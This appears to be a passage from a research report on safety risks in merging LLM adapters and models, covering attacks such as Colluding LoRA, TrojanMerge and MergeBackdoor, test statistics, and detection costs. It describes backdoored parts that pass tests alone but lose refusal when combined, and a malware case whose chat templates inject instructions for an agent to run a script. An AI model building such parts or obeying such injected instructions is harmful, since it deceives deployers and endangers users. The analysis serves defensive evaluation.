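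An average over many requests can also hide a few that the model is quite likely to answer. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a test with three replies per request. In 81.7% of request-model pairs, none of the three replies failed, and most of the failures came from a small group of requests. But three refusals are weak evidence about any one request, because by the same formula they are compatible with a model that answers it up to 63% of the time. Fifty refusals would lower that limit to 5.8%.

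Testing a part on more AdvBench requests cannot show how it handles kinds of request that the list leaves out. Kaur makes it a separate condition that the test resemble the situations in which people will use the model. In Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, for example, damage that barely showed on AdvBench was severe on another list.

### A backdoor test with the right trigger

In MergeBackdoor, Wang and colleagues knew the trigger, so they could test each part more rigorously than an ordinary user could. Even with the trigger present, the attack succeeded on the individual parts only at chance level. This is stronger evidence that the parts lacked the harmful behavior than a clean result on ordinary inputs would be.

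However, a success rate at chance level doesn't show that a part behaves normally when the trigger is present. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common labels. If it ignores the trigger and classifies every input correctly, it gives the attacker's label to the 10% of inputs that belong there. If the trigger confuses it so badly that it guesses at random, it also gives that label to 10% of inputs. Wang and colleagues trained each part to give the correct label when the trigger was present, so their parts probably ignored it. A tester could confirm this by measuring each part's accuracy on inputs with the trigger.

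Automatic detectors also found nothing wrong with the parts. But a chance-level attack success rate doesn't measure how close a part is to choosing the attacker's label. A classifier that assigns that label a probability of 1% and one that assigns it 40% may both choose the correct label every time.

### Four meanings of "benign"

Calling a part benign can mean four things. The table applies each meaning to the altered models and adapters in the two studies of refusal.

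| Meaning | Parts that meet it |
|---|---|
| It passes a fixed mark, such as a harmful response rate below 10% on AdvBench | Both *Colluding LoRA* adapters on Qwen2.5 7B; the altered Tulu 3 |
| It refuses as often as the original model, allowing for chance | The same two adapters; the altered Tulu 3, Mistral chat and OpenChat |
| It has as large a refusal margin as the original | Unknown for all of them |
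| Its author meant no harm | None |

A fixed mark is easy to apply, but the result depends on where the tester sets it. At 10%, one or both of the altered models in every TrojanMerge pair would fail, and so would the unaltered Mistral chat and OpenChat. At 30%, all six altered models would pass, but that means accepting models that answer more than a quarter of the harmful requests. With any reasonably strict mark, only the *Colluding LoRA* pair supports the claim that two parts can pass and still combine into a harmful model.

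Comparing a part with the original model is fairer to a model like Mistral chat, which answered many harmful requests before anyone altered it. By this standard, both the *Colluding LoRA* pair and the Mistral pair show harm that appears only in combination. If the comparison includes MMLU, only the *Colluding LoRA* pair still meets it. MergeBackdoor also meets the standard on the measures it uses, accuracy and response to the trigger.

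This standard depends on the tester having the right base model. The mismatched and nearly empty adapters mentioned earlier are common. Aharon and colleagues found that only 7.5% of a random sample of 80 public adapters passed checks for both faults. An adapter that does almost nothing will look safe next to the base model. Aharon and colleagues also note that an adapter that passes both checks can still contain a backdoor or weaken the model's refusals.

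Neither study directly measured the refusal margin, which matters most for predicting what a part will do in a merge. The experiments support the claim that standard tests didn't find the harm in some of the parts, but they don't rule out that those parts had moved closer to complying. If the margins were already thin, a more sensitive test of each part might have given some warning. But thin margins alone could not explain the averaged TrojanMerge models, for the reason given earlier.

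None of these parts was benign if judged by their makers' intent. Someone who believes that harmful merges come from harmful parts could fairly raise this point, although a tester cannot determine intent from a model's replies.

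## How often do harmless parts combine badly when nobody intends it?

The attack experiments show that parts which pass their tests can combine badly, but the researchers chose those parts to do so. Estimating how often this happens by accident requires parts that nobody has tampered with. Most of the evidence on such parts comes from experiments with another aim, such as the control merges in attack studies. Below, a pair counts as bad if the merged model answers harmful requests clearly more often than the base model does and than either part does alone.

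### Three merges of unaltered chat models

Before altering any models, Li and colleagues merged the two original chat models in each of their three families. The table shows how many of AdvBench's 520 requests each model answered, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Family | First model | Second model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16 (3.1%) | 42 (8.1%) | 10 (1.9%) |
| Llama 3 | 5 (1.0%) | 10 (1.9%) | 16 (3.1%) |
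| Mistral | 130 (25.0%) | 114 (21.9%) | 125 (24.0%) |

The merged Llama 2 model answered fewer harmful requests than either of its parent models, and the merged Mistral model fell between its parents. Only the merged Llama 3 model answered more than either parent.

That difference could easily be chance. If the merged Llama 3 model and its worse parent, Tulu 3, were equally likely to answer a harmful request, their 26 answers would still split 16 to 10, or more unevenly, about 32% of the time. The gap between the merged model and the Llama 3 chat model, 16 answers against 5, is less likely to be chance. If those two models were equally likely to answer, a gap at least that large would appear between 2% and 3% of the time. But a bad pair has to be worse than both of its parents, so the comparison with Tulu 3 matters more. The merged model would have needed about 23 answers, or 4.4%, to be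 clearly worse than Tulu 3.

This calculation treats the replies as separate samples, although all the models received the same requests. Comparing the models request by request would be more sensitive. If the merged model answered the same ten requests as Tulu 3 and six more, a difference this one-sided would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. If the two models answered entirely different requests, the figure would be 33%. The totals aren't enough to determine which case is closer to the truth. The merged model must have answered at least one request that both parents refused, because it answered 16 and the parents answered at most 15 between them, but one reply in 520 is well within a judge's margin of error.

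Two models can also answer similar numbers of requests without answering the same ones. The merged Mistral model's 125 answers could in principle all be to requests that both parents refused. That is unlikely, since related models tend to fail on the same requests, but ruling it out would require checking the individual replies.

Two details make these merges more reassuring. If Li and colleagues' search for the most harmful merge settings also covered the unaltered models, other settings would have been at least as safe. The merged models also scored 50.8%, 65.2% and 61.2% on the MMLU exam, close to their parents' scores, so the low rates for Llama 2 and Llama 3 aren't due to the models being too damaged to give a useful answer.

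### Sixty merges that kept refusing

The near-zero rates mentioned earlier from *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* cover many more merges. The experimenters made five fine-tuned versions of each of six chat models (Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma), one on each of five public datasets. Two datasets covered general instructions, two covered programming and one covered school mathematics. Merging every pair of versions of the same chat model gave ten merges per model, or sixty in total.

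On plain AdvBench requests, the average harmful response rate was 0.0 for both Llama 2 models and between 0.01 and 0.04 for the other four. The paper gives no unit, but the cautious reading is that these are fractions, so the highest average was 4%. If each merge received all 520 requests once, a single harmful answer among the ten merges would make the average about 0.02%, so an average of 0.01% would be impossible. However, another table in the paper lists 0.0% for every group of merges, which would fit if the figures were percentages.

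An average of 4% could mean that all ten merges answered a few requests, or that one merge answered 40% of them and the other nine answered none. The second case would be a serious failure in one pair out of ten. The paper reports only the averages, so readers can't tell how the rates varied between merges.

The experimenters also trained the parts unusually lightly, with a single pass over each dataset at a low learning rate, and each part alone had a near-zero harmful response rate. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal far more than this. Developers train public adapters in many different ways, so those adapters may be closer to answering harmful requests even before they are merged.

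The attack studies include a few more merges with ordinary parts. In the control merges of *Colluding LoRA*, adding the Shakespeare adapter to the coding adapter left the harmful response rate about the same as with the coding adapter alone, and with the mathematics adapter the model still refused reliably. These two pairs are poor evidence about ordinary downloads because the designed adapters had been trained to refuse. Harmful response rates also stayed low when Chen and colleagues merged public models with an unaltered base model as controls.

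### What a run of clean pairs proves

The formula used earlier for harmless replies also works when each trial is a whole pair. If a researcher tests N pairs, chosen at random and independently, and none is bad, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad pairs is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

| Clean pairs | Upper limit on the share of bad pairs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
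| 299 | 1.0% |

Even if ten pairs test clean, a quarter of all pairs could therefore still be bad. A researcher would need about 300 clean pairs to bring the limit down to 1%. Sending more requests to each merged model would not help much, because even 100,000 requests to ten models would mostly give information about those ten and little about other pairs.

The sixty merges in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* would give a limit of 4.9% if all were clean and independent, but they are not independent because each fine-tuned model appears in four pairs. If one model combined badly with every partner, four of the ten pairs would fail together. The five models fine-tuned from each chat model can form only two pairs with no model in common, so the sixty merges contain at most twelve such pairs. Twelve clean pairs would give a limit of 22%, and the evidence supports a limit somewhere between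 the two figures. Even those twelve pairs may not be fully independent, since the same five datasets are used with every chat model.

The limits also apply only to the population the researchers sampled. Merges of lightly trained instruction models can't establish a limit for public adapters in general, no matter how many merges are tested.

Even if only 1% of adapter pairs combined badly, that could matter at the scale of a repository. *Colluding LoRA* uses the example of a repository with 10,000 adapters, which form about 50 million pairs. At a 1% rate, half a million of those pairs would be bad, although people would never assemble most of them. A stack of five adapters contains ten pairs. If 1% of pairs were bad, independently of each other, about 10% of such stacks would contain at least one bad pair. Some of these stacks would still refuse harmful requests, because another adapter might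 counteract the bad pair.

### When only one part has the safeguard

Most of the merges so far combined models that both refused harmful requests. Merging is riskier for an ability that only one part has. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025), a study of image models, reports that merging preserves shared knowledge but can interfere with knowledge the models don't share. Hu and colleagues' blends of pretrained and chat models fit this pattern, since only the chat model had safety training and its low toxicity faded quickly.

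The Gemma 3 1B experiment by Choudhary and colleagues is a clearer case because both parts had safety training, one in refusing and the other in grading harm. Refusal largely survived the merges, as described earlier, but grading did not. On a scale from 0 to 3, the grading copy gave the right grade 77.0% of the time before merging. The table shows the merged models' accuracy, first with the original refusal copy and then with the one retrained on fewer examples.

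| Merging method | Original refusal copy | Retrained refusal copy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| SLERP (interpolation along an arc) | 12.9% | 10.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 20.0% |

Random guessing among four equally common grades would be right 25% of the time. The merged models did worse, probably because they often refused instead of giving a grade.

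Choudhary and colleagues traced the collapse to the same difference in update size that helped preserve refusal. The length of the refusal update ranged from 0.84 to 1.41 per layer, and the length of the grading update from 0.20 to 0.35. TIES favors the larger update, and where the two pushed a weight in opposite directions, it chose the refusal update's direction 73.5% of the time. The updates were almost orthogonal, so cancellation alone does not explain the collapse.

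The retraining made the refusal copy's large changes about forty times rarer. Three of the four merging methods still lost grading, and the fourth, DARE with TIES, recovered a little of it, which suggests that size is not the whole explanation. Choudhary and colleagues still regard size as the immediate cause. They propose a cleaner test that rescales the two original updates to the same length before merging them.

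None of this is combination-only harm, and whether it is an accidental loss of a safeguard depends on what the grades were used for. If a clinic used them to decide which questions should go to a doctor, the merge would have destroyed its filter. The merges with the original refusal copy were nevertheless more cautious than the unmodified chat model. They refused disguised attacks much more often and answered only 72.9% to 81.0% of harmless requests, compared with 92.9%. The failure would also be obvious, because software that expected a number would receive a refusal.

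The merge that combined DARE with TIES after the retraining is closer to a real accident. It lost nearly all the added refusal and graded poorly. If many of its replies to disguised attacks gave real help, it was more harmful than either part, since one part refused most attacks and the other usually just graded them. Even then, it would be about as safe as the original chat model, so it doesn't meet the definition of a bad pair. But a developer who had merged two safety improvements would have ended up roughly where they started. Choudhary and colleagues counted refusals, not harmful replies, so their figures don't establish whether the merged model gave real help.

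The experiment covers one small model and one pair of tasks, and doesn't show how often harmless parts combine badly. It does show that accidents are more likely when the safeguard is a small update in one part and the other part brings a large update.

### Losses that build up in a stack of public adapters

Aharon and colleagues came closest to testing what an ordinary user does. They added four public adapters, for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine, at full strength to the Llama 3.1 8B chat model. They measured the model's skills but not whether it refused harmful requests, so their results show only how much combining ordinary adapters can disrupt existing skills.

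The disturbance reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7% to 60.3%. The share of programming problems solved fell from 62.8% to 44.5%, even though one of the adapters was for code. The change on a harder mathematics test was within the noise. Halving all the coefficients restored GSM8K accuracy to 70.5% and raised the share of programming problems solved to 56.1%.

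No single adapter caused the drop in school mathematics. In a later run, Aharon and colleagues tested the model after adding each adapter, and the score fell from 70.7% to 68.5%, 65.1%, 62.9% and 61.5%. On their own, the four adapters changed the score by −2.2, −4.7, −5.3 and +1.6 percentage points. These changes sum to −10.6, and the two measurements of the full stack showed drops of 10.5 and 9.2 points. The Llama results therefore closely resemble the first invented example, in which separate losses simply add up.

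A pair of adapters for Mistral 7B behaved differently. One raised the score by 2.9 points and the other lowered it by 13.3, so the merged model would have lost 10.4 points if the effects were additive. It lost 5.1, which means it did better than the model with the worse adapter alone. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so neither comparison is precise, but they suggest that the effects of ordinary adapters can accumulate in one case and partly offset each other in another.

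Refusal could erode in the same way, with each adapter weakening it slightly. None of the experiments in this section measured refusal in a stack of three or more ordinary adapters, where small losses could add up the most.

### Adapters that do not fit or do nothing

A faulty adapter can make it look as if the combination is the problem. Aharon and colleagues added two of the faulty public adapters they had found to their four sound ones and repeated the school mathematics test. One was made for Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1, and the other had an update about fifty times smaller than the smallest update among the sound adapters.

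| Combination | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 70.7% |
| Four sound adapters | 61.5% |
| Four sound adapters and the nearly empty one | 61.2% |
| Four sound adapters and the Llama 3 one | 38.1% |
| Original set, with the two faulty adapters in place of the code and medical ones | 49.1% |

Merging looked about 12 points more damaging in the original set than in the sound set, and the mismatched adapter accounts for nearly all of that difference. The damage was accidental, but it came from one adapter that didn't fit the base model, not from two good adapters combining badly. Anyone can find the mismatch by reading the adapter's configuration file, which named Llama 3. A quick look at the model's behavior would probably miss it, because on ten short prompts the mismatched adapter changed the model's output by an amount typical of sound adapters.

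Pass rates are also low beyond the two base models mentioned earlier. Aharon and colleagues checked 40 adapters for each of five base models, and only 18 of the 200 passed. Many of the rest would work well on the version they were made for, so the figure reflects what a careless user would download rather than the quality of the adapters.

Mismatched adapters could raise an estimate of how often harmless parts combine badly if a researcher blamed the combination for the damage they do, while nearly empty adapters would lower it by making pairs look too safe. Of the 35 Llama 3.1 adapters that loaded properly, 10 were nearly empty, so about half of all random pairs drawn from the 35 would contain at least one.

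### Merging models that have forgotten something

Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge from a model, which is called unlearning, instead of teaching it to refuse. Merging might undo this. If one model has unlearned a dangerous subject and the other has not, averaging them applies only half of the update that removed the knowledge. By the reasoning about shared and unshared knowledge, the merged model could regain some of it.

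The experiments so far suggest the opposite, but they tested an easier case. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) made three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One could no longer recognize ships, another airplanes, and the third cats. A merge of the first two could recognize neither ships nor airplanes, and a merge of all three could recognize none of the three classes. The merged model also got worse at recognizing most other things and better at a few, including frogs, and the experimenters could not explain why. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning competition, merged two language models with complementary strengths to balance forgetting against the knowledge the team wanted to keep.

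In both cases, every model in the merge had gone through unlearning. There seems to be no published test in which a merge brought unlearned knowledge back. The obvious test would be to include a model that never unlearned the subject. The CLIP result also covers only image recognition, so it doesn't show what happens when people merge image generators from which developers have erased a style or a person.

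### How to measure the rate

Song and Zheng warn in their survey that merged models may show unsafe behavior that none of their parts had. Their warning doesn't establish how often this happens, and the experiments above don't measure the rate among merges that people publish and download. A study could measure that rate with existing methods.

Measuring how often this happens would need two samples. Random pairs of public adapters would show how often combinations fail in general, and published merges that name their parts would show how often users encounter failures. The second rate might well be lower, because people usually try a merge before publishing it and can discard one that is obviously broken.

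The random sample of 300 pairs with no shared adapters requires 600 adapters that fit the base model and have some effect. In the Llama 3.1 sample of Aharon and colleagues, 15% of the adapters passed their audit, so finding 600 at that rate would mean screening about 4,000 candidates. They mention a 2026 project that reused about 1,000 public adapters for the same model. If 15% of those passed, they would form only 75 separate pairs, and even if none of them combined badly, the upper limit on the rate of bad combinations would be 3.9%. The study would probably have to draw on several base models, or use each adapter in more than one pair and account for the overlap in its statistics.

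The researchers would then test the base model, all 600 adapters alone, and each pair both summed and averaged, because losses in refusal margin that simply add can break a summed model but not an averaged one. That makes 1,201 models, and with 500 requests each, the study would collect about 600,000 replies. The requests should come from more than one list, since AdvBench has missed damage that another list revealed. Measuring the log-odds of refusal as well would show how much each adapter reduced the refusal margin, and whether the pairs that failed were those whose adapters had the smallest margins when tested alone.

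The researchers should also decide in advance what counts as bad. One reasonable rule is to count a pair as bad if its harmful response rate is at least ten percentage points higher than the base model's and each part's. A rule based only on statistical significance would produce false alarms, because 300 comparisons at the 5% level would flag about 15 pairs even if none were bad. Testing the flagged pairs again on new requests would leave fewer than one false alarm on average. For every pair that failed both times, the researchers could merge each part with an unrelated adapter to see whether the harm came from that particular pairing.

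If none of the 300 pairs failed, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such pairs fail. If three failed, their best estimate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 2.9%.

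## Would anyone assemble a harmful combination outside the laboratory?

A planted pair of adapters does no harm until someone loads both. In the experiments, the researchers loaded both themselves, at settings they knew would work. Outside the laboratory, an attacker can plant the adapters but depends on strangers to load them together at settings that work.

### Four things that have to happen

One author has to publish all the parts. A user has to pick exactly those parts, combine them at settings that preserve the effect, and deploy the result without checking that it still refuses harmful requests. If D people download the first part, the expected number of harmful deployments is

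D × p × s × u

Here p is the share of those people who also load the other parts, s is the share of that group whose settings preserve the effect, and u is the share of people meeting both conditions who deploy without testing.

| Step | Available data |
|---|---|
| An attacker publishes all the parts | No reported case, though attackers have uploaded other kinds of malicious model |
| A user picks exactly those parts | Download figures, but nothing on which parts people use together |
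| The settings preserve the effect | Laboratory measurements, but no survey of the settings people choose |
| The user deploys without a test | None |

Nobody can estimate the product reliably, but an invented example suggests which step matters most. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, gathered 958 usable public adapters for the Llama 3.1 8B chat model. Suppose a pool of this size contains a planted pair, 200 people download the first adapter of the pair, and half of the users get through each of the last two steps. If each person picks one partner at random from the other 957 adapters, the expected number of harmful deployments is 200 × (1/957) × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.05. If 10% of the 200 instead follow a recommendation to use the pair together, the expected number is 5.

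Raising s or u from 0.5 to 1 would only double these results, while the recommendation raises the first result almost a hundredfold. The risk therefore depends mainly on whether something steers users toward the parts that are harmful together.

### How one user ends up with all the parts

A user is very unlikely to combine the parts by chance, and the odds fall as the number of parts grows. A pool of 958 adapters contains 458,403 pairs and about 146 million sets of three. *Colluding LoRA* describes two or three adapters as the best compromise for an attacker, because each additional part makes it less likely that a user will assemble the full set.

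They also assumed that an attacker would encourage people to combine the adapters. The attacker might present them as a complementary suite, or recommend in their documentation that people use them together. Such advice would look ordinary for a pair like the Shakespeare and mathematics adapters, which do different jobs. People who follow advice about which adapters to load may also follow advice about how to combine them, so s could be high among people who load both adapters.

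There is no evidence on how many people would follow such a recommendation. The experimenters responsibly kept their harmful adapters off public repositories, so they have no data on how real users would have behaved.

According to Hugging Face (2026), about half of the models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads. The number of people who have both parts of a pair can't exceed the number who have the less popular part, so an unknown author would struggle to reach many users directly.

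However, a single harmful combination can reach many people if the person who assembles it has an audience. Hugging Face reports that individuals and small groups who adapt and redistribute models now influence much of what typical users can run. If one of them merged a planted pair and published the result, everyone who downloaded it would get the harmful model without assembling anything. But the harmful behavior would then be in a single file, so testing that file could reveal it.

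Software could also choose which adapters to combine. In one method that Liu and colleagues tested, a program ranks public adapters by their accuracy on the user's task and merges the best ones, so nobody has to read the documentation. It then fits separate coefficients for different parts of the network. An attacker could not predict these coefficients, so the harmful behavior of a planted pair might not appear.

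### How common adapters and merges are

Adapters are plentiful. *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated dataset on Hugging Face, lists 134,553 models derived from those of the Chinese developer Qwen, and 94,320 of them (70%) are adapters. It lists almost 90,000 more adapters for models from Google, Meta and Black Forest Labs, a maker of image generators. Liu and colleagues report hundreds of thousands of adapters across the whole site.

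Merged models are much harder to count. The same dataset has a column for them, but it contains only zeros. That can't be right, because the mergekit-community page on the same site lists models that people made with a graphical version of MergeKit, including one based on Qwen2.5.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that merges were considerably rarer than other kinds of derived model. They could count only the relationships that uploaders had declared, and those declarations are unreliable. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical metadata field missing or wrong.

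Merges also seem to make up a small share of model downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to models derived by supervised fine-tuning, 16% to continued pretraining and 4% to quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save space. Quantization ranks third, so merging should account for no more than 4%. But people often merge models that others have already fine-tuned, and the study counts second rounds of derivation separately, so this ranking may miss some merges.

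None of these figures covers private use. A developer who merges two downloads on a company server has no need to publish the result, and a stack of adapters may exist only while the model is running. The number of published merges is therefore a poor guide to how often people combine adapters or models.

Combining strangers' models may help less than many people expect. For each of four models, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged random subsets of twelve public fine-tuned versions and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Only one merging method, task arithmetic, reliably beat the starting model, and its average gain was generally below 1%.

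Liu and colleagues tested merges of public adapters on 62 tasks, with 100 examples per task. The merges could improve on the base model but offered little advantage over training a new adapter on the same examples. When the merge included that new adapter, adding adapters with random weights helped about as much as adding public ones.

A developer who knows these results has little reason to merge public models in the hope of a general improvement. But neither study shows that loading two adapters for different jobs is pointless, and an attacker who planted a harmful pair would rely on developers doing this.

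Many merges may use only components from within one organization. Hitit and colleagues note that organizations often accumulate dozens of their own fine-tuned models. If every component is internal, an outside attacker has no direct way to supply one, and the main concern is that someone will create a harmful combination by accident.

### Whether ordinary settings preserve the effect

The effect usually weakens when the planted parts contribute little or unequally, as the merge settings described earlier showed. Li and colleagues saw safety deteriorate markedly across their three model families once the overall coefficient reached about 0.6. Randomly deleting 80% of each update with DARE lowered the Llama 3 rate to 14.2%, but the Mistral rate stayed above 63% however much they deleted.

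The settings people ordinarily choose when combining models offer little protection. People who average two models often give them equal shares, and Li and colleagues found their attack most effective when the shares were similar. Stacking gives each adapter a coefficient of 1, the setting at which the *Colluding LoRA* pair was trained. The map of that pair's losses also suggests that its effect would persist after small changes to the coefficients.

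If the user averages the parts, adding more of them should weaken the harmful behavior. In an average of six models, two planted ones make up one third of the total, which is below the range where Li and colleagues saw the strongest effects. The other four models would also contribute their own tendency to refuse. This is only an inference, since the experiments never merged more than two models.

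Hitit and colleagues, however, ran task arithmetic with every coefficient at 1.0 instead of averaging, and performance improved steadily as they included more models. A user who copied that recipe would avoid the dilution that averaging causes.

An attack that needs no trigger is most likely to fail at the last step, because a few harmful requests would probably expose it. If a merged model answers 90% of plain harmful requests, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing three independent ones in a row. Nobody seems to have measured how many people run even this small test. *When Models Meet Users* offers weak evidence, citing an analysis of 159,000 models in which only 18% reported information about bias. Some uploaders may test without documenting it, and a company with customers to protect may be more careful than a hobbyist.

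### What attackers have actually uploaded

There seems to be no public report of an attacker planting adapters or models that become harmful only when combined. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026. The scan found attacks of a different kind, in five malicious models from two actors, or about one model in 655,000. The five models were downloaded 2,428 times in total, but the number of people affected may be lower because one person can download a model several times.

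All five were GGUF files, a common format for running models on one's own computer. The attacks did not depend on combining weights. One actor hid a Windows program for remote access at the end of two model files, in a section that model-loading software does not read. The actor later rewrote the files' chat templates, the small programs that format a conversation before it is passed to the model. The new templates included an instruction for the model to begin its answers with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and start the hidden program.

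When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the other actor's templates inserted false instructions for an AI agent to download and run a script.

The first attack resembles a planted pair in that the hidden program did nothing by itself. Düzgün reports that the actor armed the template days after planting it, so at least one real attacker has been willing to publish something dormant and wait. But both pieces were in a file the attacker controlled, so no user had to find and combine them.

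The scan could not have found a planted combination, because Düzgün's tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden data without running the model. An adapter that weakens refusal only alongside a particular partner can have a normal template and no hidden data, and its weights would look like any other list of numbers. The scan also could not cover private repositories, merges on people's own machines, or files already deleted.

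This kind of search cannot detect planted pairs, so finding none should not change anyone's estimate of how many exist. The scan is still useful evidence of attackers' activity on the site and of the methods some of them choose.

### Why anyone would bother

People openly publish versions of popular models with the refusals removed, usually labeled "uncensored". Someone who wants answers to harmful requests has almost no reason to hide that behavior in two adapters and load both, because downloading one of these models is much easier.

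A harmful combination would deceive a developer who believes the combined model is safe. Suppose a tutoring company tests a mathematics adapter and a style adapter separately, then loads both onto a chat model. The company expects the model's refusals to protect its students. Most of them would never look for an uncensored model, so the availability of such models elsewhere doesn't make dangerous advice from the tutor any less harmful to them.

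This reply explains who could be harmed, but it doesn't give an attacker much of a motive. Someone might want to embarrass a company or expose its users to harmful answers. But making a model stop refusing requests would not give the attacker control of anyone's computer, and the attacker would have to find out which products contained the pair. Both actors in the November scan wanted to run code on other people's machines. One of them exploited the demand for uncensored models by using them as bait for this more conventional attack.

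Even an attacker who wants to sabotage a deployed model has simpler methods than a matched pair. A single backdoored adapter requires only one download. Chen and colleagues built a model that becomes harmful when merged with partners the attacker has never seen, so the user doesn't have to find one particular second part. In the formula above, p would be the share of downloaders who merge the model with any suitable partner, which could be far larger than the share who choose a specific one. That attack needs a trigger, but an attacker who planned to send the requests personally could include it.

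## Can a harmful combination be found before it is used?

A repository could test combinations of the adapters it hosts, and a deployer (a person or company that puts a model into use) could test combinations of the adapters it plans to load. *Colluding LoRA* argues that checking every combination in a repository of 10,000 adapters is computationally intractable. That is right, although it is debatable for pairs alone. But most deployers have so few combinations that they could test them all in an afternoon.

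### How many combinations there are

A pool of n adapters contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more. The second number is the 2ⁿ possible subsets minus the empty set and the n single adapters.

| Adapters | Pairs | Triples | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 166,616,670,000 | a number with 3,011 digits |

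To convert these counts into computing time, suppose that each test uses AdvBench's 520 requests and that replies average 300 tokens (word fragments). Suppose also that one graphics processor, running a model with about eight billion weights on many requests at once, generates 2,000 tokens a second in total. Testing one combination then takes 78 seconds, excluding the judge's time.

| Test | Replies | Time on one processor | Cost at $2 an hour |
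|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 combinations of 5 adapters | 13,520 | 34 minutes | about $1 |
| All pairs of 10,000 adapters | 26 billion | 124 years | $2.2 million |
| All triples of 10,000 adapters | 87 trillion | 412,000 years | $7.2 billion |

The speed and price are rough assumptions, but even if they were off by a factor of three, the deployer's test would still be cheap and testing every triple in the repository would still be impractical. A large company could test every pair by running a thousand processors for 45 days, but it would also have to keep up with new uploads, each of which adds 10,000 pairs and nine days of work for one processor. Testing every pair would still miss harm that appears only when three or four adapters are combined.

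### How a repository could narrow the search

Adapters can be combined only if they fit the same base model. If the 10,000 adapters were spread evenly over ten base models, there would be 4,995,000 usable pairs instead of 49,995,000.

The repository could save even more by first sending each pair only 20 harmful requests and giving the full test to any pair that answers at least three. If the requests are independent, a pair that answers half of all harmful requests has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being missed. A pair that answers 1% of them, like the unaltered Llama 3 chat model, has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the full test. Checking all 50 million pairs would take about 43,000 processor-hours and cost roughly $85,000. The short test would miss pairs that only slightly weaken refusal, and it would be useless for a base model like Mistral's, which already answers a quarter of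 the requests.

Some harmful combinations can be predicted without testing any pairs. If the losses of refusal margin from separate adapters add up, the repository's operators can measure the margin with each adapter alone, subtract it from the base model's margin, and add the losses for any set. For 10,000 adapters, this takes 10,000 measurements, which also cover triples and larger sets. However, this method can't find harm that comes from interaction, as in the averaged TrojanMerge models.

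The repository could also test adapters in groups. Ten adapters loaded together contain 45 pairs, so about 1.1 million groups could in principle cover all 50 million pairs. But a group can pass because one adapter counteracts a harmful pair, or fail because ten ordinary adapters together have weakened the model's refusal. Aharon and colleagues found that four sound adapters were enough to lower a model's score in school mathematics by about ten points, so a stack of ten may not behave much like any pair inside it. There seems to be no published trial of group testing for this purpose.

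Testing the pairs most likely to be used together first is more promising, and *Colluding LoRA* recommends prioritizing high-risk merge patterns. A repository can see which adapters share an author, which ones their documentation recommends using together, and perhaps which ones the same accounts download. If it tested each adapter with its 20 most likely partners, it would run at most 200,000 full tests, or 0.4% of all pairs, for less than $9,000. A planted pair is unlikely to do much harm unless something steers users toward it, and if that is a public recommendation, the repository can use it to find the pair. The method would miss pairs that people choose for reasons the repository can't see.

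However well it chooses the pairs, a repository doesn't know what coefficients or merging method people will use. The deployer does.

### What a deployer can test

Researchers routinely run tests on this scale. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* tested all ten pairs from a pool of five models. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) sent 400 HarmBench requests to each of 120 merged models, for a total of 48,000 replies. That is more than three times as many as the 26 combinations of five adapters would need.

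A deployer who always loads the same five adapters needs to test only that combination. If it fails, the deployer can retest it five times, leaving out a different adapter each time. If two of the adapters are a planted pair, the model will refuse harmful requests again only when one of those two is missing, so these five tests would identify the pair. Testing the base model and each adapter alone would then show whether the harm appears only in combination.

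There can be too many combinations to test when software picks adapters separately for each user or request. With 20 adapters and at most three loaded at once, there are 1,330 combinations, which one processor could test in 29 hours. If the software could load any subset, the same processor would need two and a half years. A deployer can limit how many adapters load together, or allow only combinations that have passed a test.

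Adjustable coefficients multiply the work further. Ma and colleagues tried each update at five strengths from 0.2 to 1.0. If a deployer might use any of those strengths for any of five adapters, the 26 combinations become

10 × 5² + 10 × 5³ + 5 × 5⁴ + 5⁵ = 7,750

which would take one processor a week. Even this grid leaves out some useful settings. When Aharon and colleagues let a search choose coefficients for their public adapters, it gave the mathematics adapter a coefficient of −0.5, which means subtracting the adapter. Wang and colleagues, who allow 50 hours of computing to evaluate their backdoored language models, note that TIES is especially slow to check because it has so many possible settings. They suggest using wider steps when computing power is short.

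Testing coefficients at wider intervals may be enough to catch severe failures. Li and colleagues found high harmful response rates over a broad range of coefficients, so a tester who tried only 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 would have noticed the problem. If every part lowers the refusal margin and their effects only add, the largest coefficients are the worst case and one test there covers all the smaller ones, but this is not guaranteed if the parts interact. A deployer normally ships only one group of settings, and can avoid testing a range of coefficients by choosing the settings before testing.

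### What a test of the assembled model finds

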